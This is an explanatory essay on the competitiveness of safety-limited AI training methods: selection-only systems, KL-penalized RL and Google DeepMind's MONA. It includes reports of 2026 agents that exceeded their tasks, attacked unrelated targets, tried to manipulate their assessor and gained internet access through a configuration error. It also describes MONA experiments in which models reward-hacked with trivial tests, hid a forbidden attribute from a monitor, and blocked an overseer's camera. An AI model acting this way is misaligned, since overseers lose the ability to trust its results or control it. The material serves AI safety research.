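The commenter on Byrnes's post about approval-directed agents relied on the last two premises in expecting someone to copy any limited design and remove the limit. The commenter made the remark in passing while discussing whether the existence of good people proves that safe, powerful AI is possible. The commenter suspected that people who do good may do so partly because their intelligence is limited, and that nobody could keep an AI limited in the same way. Removing the limit from a selection-only system would be especially easy. RL needs little more than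 a model to train and a score to use as the reward, and a rival who copied the system would get both, since its selector already scores the proposer's drafts.

Whether the ceiling is real depends on the field. FunSearch beat the best human result on cap sets, while AlphaCode 2 stayed below the best programmers. A ceiling is most likely where answers are hard to check, as with a plan for fixing leaking pipes.

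### Cheap to train, or good enough to buy

Evan Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, distinguished two ways a safer method can fall behind. *Training competitiveness* depends on whether a team with a reasonable lead could train the system without losing that lead. *Performance competitiveness* depends on whether the finished system would do the jobs people want advanced AI for.

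Selection-only systems do well on training competitiveness because the developer needs a base model and a selector and can skip RL, which Hubinger expected to be expensive when the training environment is complex or involves the real world. But he added that the savings don't matter if powerful systems require RL. In 2020 he considered it an open question whether they do, and suggested that a model might learn to act as an agent by imitating a person.

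A ceiling would hurt performance competitiveness, though perhaps only for some jobs. Hubinger expected the imitative form of iterated distillation and amplification to be competitive at highly cognitive work, such as general decision-making, but not at fine motor control. Even at cognitive work, its performance would not be competitive if the hardest problems need sudden insights that groups of people can't reproduce by dividing up the problem. By this reasoning, a utility might buy a human-like AI for planning and still want another kind of AI to control its digging robots.

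Hubinger rejects doing nothing because it is safe but leaves the world no better off. A selection-only system too weak for anyone to use would have the same defect. But he doesn't require a safe system to win the whole market. It could also reduce the danger by showing others how to build safe AI, or by being "powerful enough to assist with future alignment research".

### Whether human-level work is enough

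Someone who accepts that lower bar can argue that a ceiling near the human level would be a minor drawback. A utility that wants a leak-reduction plan as good as its best engineer's, by Monday and for $100, doesn't need one that no human could write. A company that sold such plans to every utility in the country would make a lot of money.

Christiano gave an economic reason to take this seriously in a 2021 interview on AXRP, Daniel Filan's AI safety podcast. He estimated that the cost of getting the same work from an AI system halves in roughly a year. This matters little while AI does only a small part of the world's work, but once AI systems can replace researchers and labourers, he said, doubling their number is "more like having twice as many humans doing twice as much work". If the cost halved every year, a company that could afford 1,000 copies of an AI engineer this year could run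 8,000 for the same money in three years, even if the copies were no cleverer.

Christiano acknowledged that bottlenecks would keep total output from doubling each time, but he still expected only one to five years between AI that doubles human productivity and AI that makes human labour obsolete. He was explaining why change might be fast, not defending a ceiling. However, his argument starts from AI systems no better than people, so it supports the view that human-level work, done cheaply by many copies, would be enough to transform an economy.

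The same reasoning applies to safety research. If 1,000 copies of a competent researcher each worked ten times as fast as she does, they would do 10,000 years of her work every year. If that work reduced the alignment tax on more powerful methods, the selection-only system would need to stay competitive only until then.

This hope depends on someone being able to judge the research and on the copies being able to do it, and both are hard to guarantee. Ten thousand years of research would overwhelm human readers unless they could check it the way a test suite checks a program. If Byrnes is right about frozen models, the copies couldn't spend those years learning a new field. He thinks the AI systems Christiano hoped to build would matter about as much to the main danger as search engines do, because someone will sooner or later build something far more capable.

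Human-level systems could also be dangerous in large numbers. Christiano imagined 100 billion of them alongside 10 billion people. He said the systems together would be much more powerful than the people, who might be unable to take the work back if it went badly. He also doubted that people would have "a nice way to opt out" if no alternative was as efficient. The competitive argument therefore applies to human-level AI too, since a firm that refused to use it would fall behind firms that did.

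Buyers are more likely than rivals to be satisfied with human-level work. The chief engineer's customers won't leave her just because another city's plan saves one percentage point more water. But a drug company could lose the entire market for its drug if a competitor finds a better one.

### Why developers trained instead of sampling

In competitive programming, developers chose between selection and RL when no one was trying to preserve a ceiling. AlphaCode and its successor relied on huge numbers of samples, while from 2024 OpenAI put more of its effort into RL. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* reports that GPT-4o, a general model that doesn't reason at length before answering, had a Codeforces rating of 808, better than 11 per cent of competitors. The RL-trained o1 reached 1673, better than 89 per cent, without a hand-designed selection method. OpenAI's o3 later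 beat the score that o1-ioi could have achieved with a perfect selector. Researchers disagree about whether RL finds solutions that sampling can't reach or only makes reachable ones more likely, but a customer who asks once gets a better answer either way.

RL also helped where a selector had little information for choosing among candidates. HackerRank Astra, a set of 65 programming projects, has no public tests, so a system like AlphaCode couldn't use them to filter its candidates. OpenAI reports that the share of projects completed at the first attempt rose by about 10 per cent from GPT-4o to an early version of o1, and by another 3 per cent to o1, reaching 63.9 per cent. These gains are much smaller than those in contests.

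The other attraction of training is its cost. Suppose a selection-only system needs 1,000 drafts for each answer, at ten cents a draft, and an RL-trained model does as well with ten. Sampling then costs $100 per answer and the trained model costs $1. If the training costs $10 million, it pays for itself after

$10,000,000 / ($100 − $1) ≈ 101,000 answers.

A utility with 50 questions a year would need about 2,000 years to ask the roughly 100,000 questions it takes to recover the cost of training, while a company that answers 10 million such questions a day would need about 15 minutes. The pressure to train therefore falls mostly on large AI companies, though their customers share the savings.

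These figures are invented, but real contest systems have used computation on a similar scale. The open-model system that earned a gold-medal score on the 2025 IOI problems processed about 14.6 billion tokens to write and judge its programs. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, the six problems would cost $14,600.

Developers don't need to abandon the limit just to save compute, however. Distilling the selected answers into the proposer would also reduce sampling to about one draw per question, and perfect distillation would keep the original bound on disasters. A developer who goes further must want answers that best-of-1,000 can't find.

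The move to RL is good evidence that developers will use a stronger method when they have one. It is weaker evidence about what they would do if the limit protected them from something they feared, because AlphaCode's developers used selection to solve more problems, not to make the system safe. RL also did not replace sampling, since o3 and the NVIDIA system that outscored every human at the 2026 IOI still drew many programs for each problem.

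### The pauses of 2026

In 2026 developers began to fear what RL was producing. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described a group of AI agents that went beyond their assigned tasks, attacked unrelated targets and tried to manipulate the system assessing them. This was the July incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

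OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused deployment-focused RL training for two weeks. Anthropic reported on 31 August that it had paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, the technology columnist M.G. Siegler (2026) compared the situation to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers slow down behind a safety car. He called the comparison imperfect because AI companies had no formal agreement to slow down.

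A longer stoppage seemed possible in September, when an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed. OpenAI also barred internet access. RL training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

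These pauses show that developers can make some sacrifices despite competition. But the companies stopped RL to contain it better, and OpenAI then resumed it. A pause also delays a developer by a few weeks, whereas a ceiling puts it at a disadvantage for as long as it keeps the method, so a company that accepts a pause might well refuse a ceiling.

Amodei has argued for slowing AI development without stopping it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he called for companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing the risks could keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first.

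Anthropic has since accepted some delays on its own. It postponed the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that no security incident prompted the delay, and that Anthropic also adopted an experimental 14-day wait before a newly trained model may work on the capabilities of the next one. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei describes these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

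ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that an outside review found Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a six-week delay loses about as much progress as Anthropic would have made in 12 weeks at the old pace. The estimate is hard for others to check because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative.

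Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions partly by saying that the details might be "a roadmap for others to go faster". He acknowledged that Anthropic also had commercial reasons for secrecy, but his explanation still supports the premise that rivals would copy whatever works.

Rivals also kept releasing models. In late November, Zvi Mowshowitz noted in his weekly newsletter, *AI #196*, that OpenAI had released Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, and he thought Google's new Gemini Neon was potentially very good. OpenAI had also published how its models' perplexity after pretraining had improved, and proposed using this as a measure for pacing. This perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, so a limit based on it alone would restrict imitation and leave developers free to do more RL.

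Amodei accepts that commercial pressure drives a race to the bottom, but thinks companies can also compete to be responsible. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he tells them to say so to the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. This is his own account, and he has an interest in the conclusion. The practices he describes also don't include a permanent limit on what a model can do.

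He doesn't think voluntary action is enough, because a single company that refused to comply could endanger the public. He therefore wants a law that would, among other things, make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to advance the next one, except on safety work. Companies might also need exemptions from antitrust law to agree on limits among themselves. The premise that nobody can hold rivals back is therefore fairly accurate today, but a legislature could make it false, at least within its own country.

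### Penalizing distance from the base model

A developer who gives up strict selection doesn't have to accept unconstrained optimization. One option is to train with RL but charge the model for moving away from its base model. Training then maximizes

average reward − β × KL divergence from the base model,

where β sets the price of moving away. With ideal training, the model multiplies the base model's probability for each output by exp(reward / β), then rescales the results so that they add up to one. If rewards run from 0 to 1, no output can become more than exp(1/β) times as likely as before. A β of 0.217 gives a limit of about 100, the same as best-of-100. A β of 0.1 gives about 22,000, and as β approaches zero the limit disappears.

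Suppose the base model writes one brilliant plan in 10,000 attempts, and the reward is 1 for that plan and 0 for everything else. With β at 0.1, the ideally trained model writes the brilliant plan about 69 per cent of the time. If the base model also wrote a disastrous plan once in a billion attempts, that plan could appear at most about once in 45,000 attempts after training, even if the reward model mistakenly gave it a reward of 1. A disastrous plan that was as common as the brilliant one before training, and received the same reward, would appear just as often as the brilliant one afterwards.

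Sessa and colleagues proved that best-of-n matches an ideal form of RL with a particular reward and penalty, so selection falls on this same scale. A developer under commercial pressure could loosen the limit gradually by lowering β a little with each new model, rather than removing it in one step. Real training only approximates the ideal form of RL.

In *MONA*, a Google DeepMind study, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) expect this general kind of regularization to help only in the short term against *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. They argue that it depends too much on people detecting the problem, which will become harder as AI systems learn strategies that people don't understand.

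### Judging the steps

Developers can also reward the steps of a model's work, not only the result. For example, a developer training a model on mathematics can reward each sound line of reasoning, so that a lucky guess after a bad argument gets less reward. Farquhar and colleagues trace this idea, *process supervision*, to Uesato and colleagues (2022) and Lightman and colleagues (2023).

Good feedback on each step isn't enough if training adds the rewards together. Suppose the chief engineer rates each section of a plan as the model writes it. An early section on costs might look reasonable but contain an assumption that makes every later section look better. Ordinary RL gives the early section credit for the later ratings, so the model learns to include the assumption.

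Farquhar and colleagues' method, *myopic optimization with non-myopic approval* (MONA), removes that credit. Ordinary RL teaches a model to choose the action with the highest

reward now + expected rewards later.

MONA teaches it to choose the action with the highest

reward now + the overseer's approval,

where the approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later on. The model can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer, because it gains nothing from a later reward that she didn't foresee.

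### What MONA gained and what it gave up

The researchers compared MONA with ordinary RL on three tasks, giving both methods the same feedback. In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote a program to pass them. Another language model graded the tests on whether they were valid and correct, but not on whether they covered the whole problem. Suppose thorough tests and trivial ones both earn 0.9, and the program then earns 0.6 on the thorough tests and 1.0 on the trivial ones. Ordinary RL trains on the totals, 1.5 and 1.9, so it reinforces writing trivial tests. MONA trains the test-writing step only on the grade for the tests, which is 0.9 in both cases, so it doesn't favor the trivial ones.

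The actual results followed this pattern. With ordinary RL, the model learned to write tests that were correct but too simple, and earned a high reward for programs that did badly on a separate, better set of tests. The MONA model earned a lower measured reward but wrote better programs. The alignment tax in this case appeared only in the developers' measured reward, but a company that used that reward to choose between the two models would have picked the worse one.

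The experiment was somewhat artificial. Gemini was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. They believe this affected the learning in subtle ways.

In the second task, a model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. Ordinary RL taught the model to signal nationality through tone. It described identical finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and its decisions then scored higher than should have been possible without knowing the nationality. MONA reached roughly the best score possible without that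 knowledge, so it did give up reward here, but only the reward for using nationality, which the designers had forbidden.

In one run, the researchers mistakenly rewarded mentions of nationality, and the RL-trained model still concealed it in the summary. They think the model was already reluctant to bring it up before training, so the monitor may not have taught it to hide nationality.

In the third task, a simple program on a grid earned a point for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ended the game when it saw a box go in. Programs that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole. MONA's program, which optimized one step at a time, pushed in a single box as intended. The researchers then let programs optimize over several steps before relying on the overseer's approval. Longer horizons tended to improve performance but led to the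 camera trick more often. When the approval was less accurate, a program needed a longer horizon to do well. Developers can therefore move MONA gradually towards ordinary RL, much as they can lower β.

The approval must not depend on observed outcomes. In a variation of the loan task, the researchers let a frozen copy of the model finish the task and used its result as the approval. The trained model learned to pass nationality to the frozen copy, and the hidden signal returned. An overseer who asked a prediction market to judge the AI's actions might have a similar problem, because traders could notice the signal and bet on a high reward without telling her why.

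MONA relaxes the reach limit by training the model to produce approved actions more often, but it keeps the recognition limit. Farquhar and colleagues expect that something like AlphaGo's move 37 would be difficult or impossible to learn this way, because the foresight behind it surprised people. They still think MONA could outperform both humans and imitation, because people can judge plans they couldn't have made. MONA doesn't prevent one-step hacks, such as a program that contains the expected test answers instead of computing them.

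The researchers don't recommend MONA for today's systems. They advise closer monitoring first, because people can probably still detect and fix reward hacking before it does catastrophic harm. Developers who followed this advice would accept MONA's lower performance only once their systems were capable enough to hide reward hacking. By then, those systems might also be finding many good strategies that no human understands, so MONA would sacrifice more performance than it does now.

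A law like the one Amodei proposes could change that calculation by letting regulators block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match. A developer that could show its training gave no reward for hidden multi-step tricks might get permission to sell a model while a less careful rival waited. Amodei has not proposed specific thresholds.
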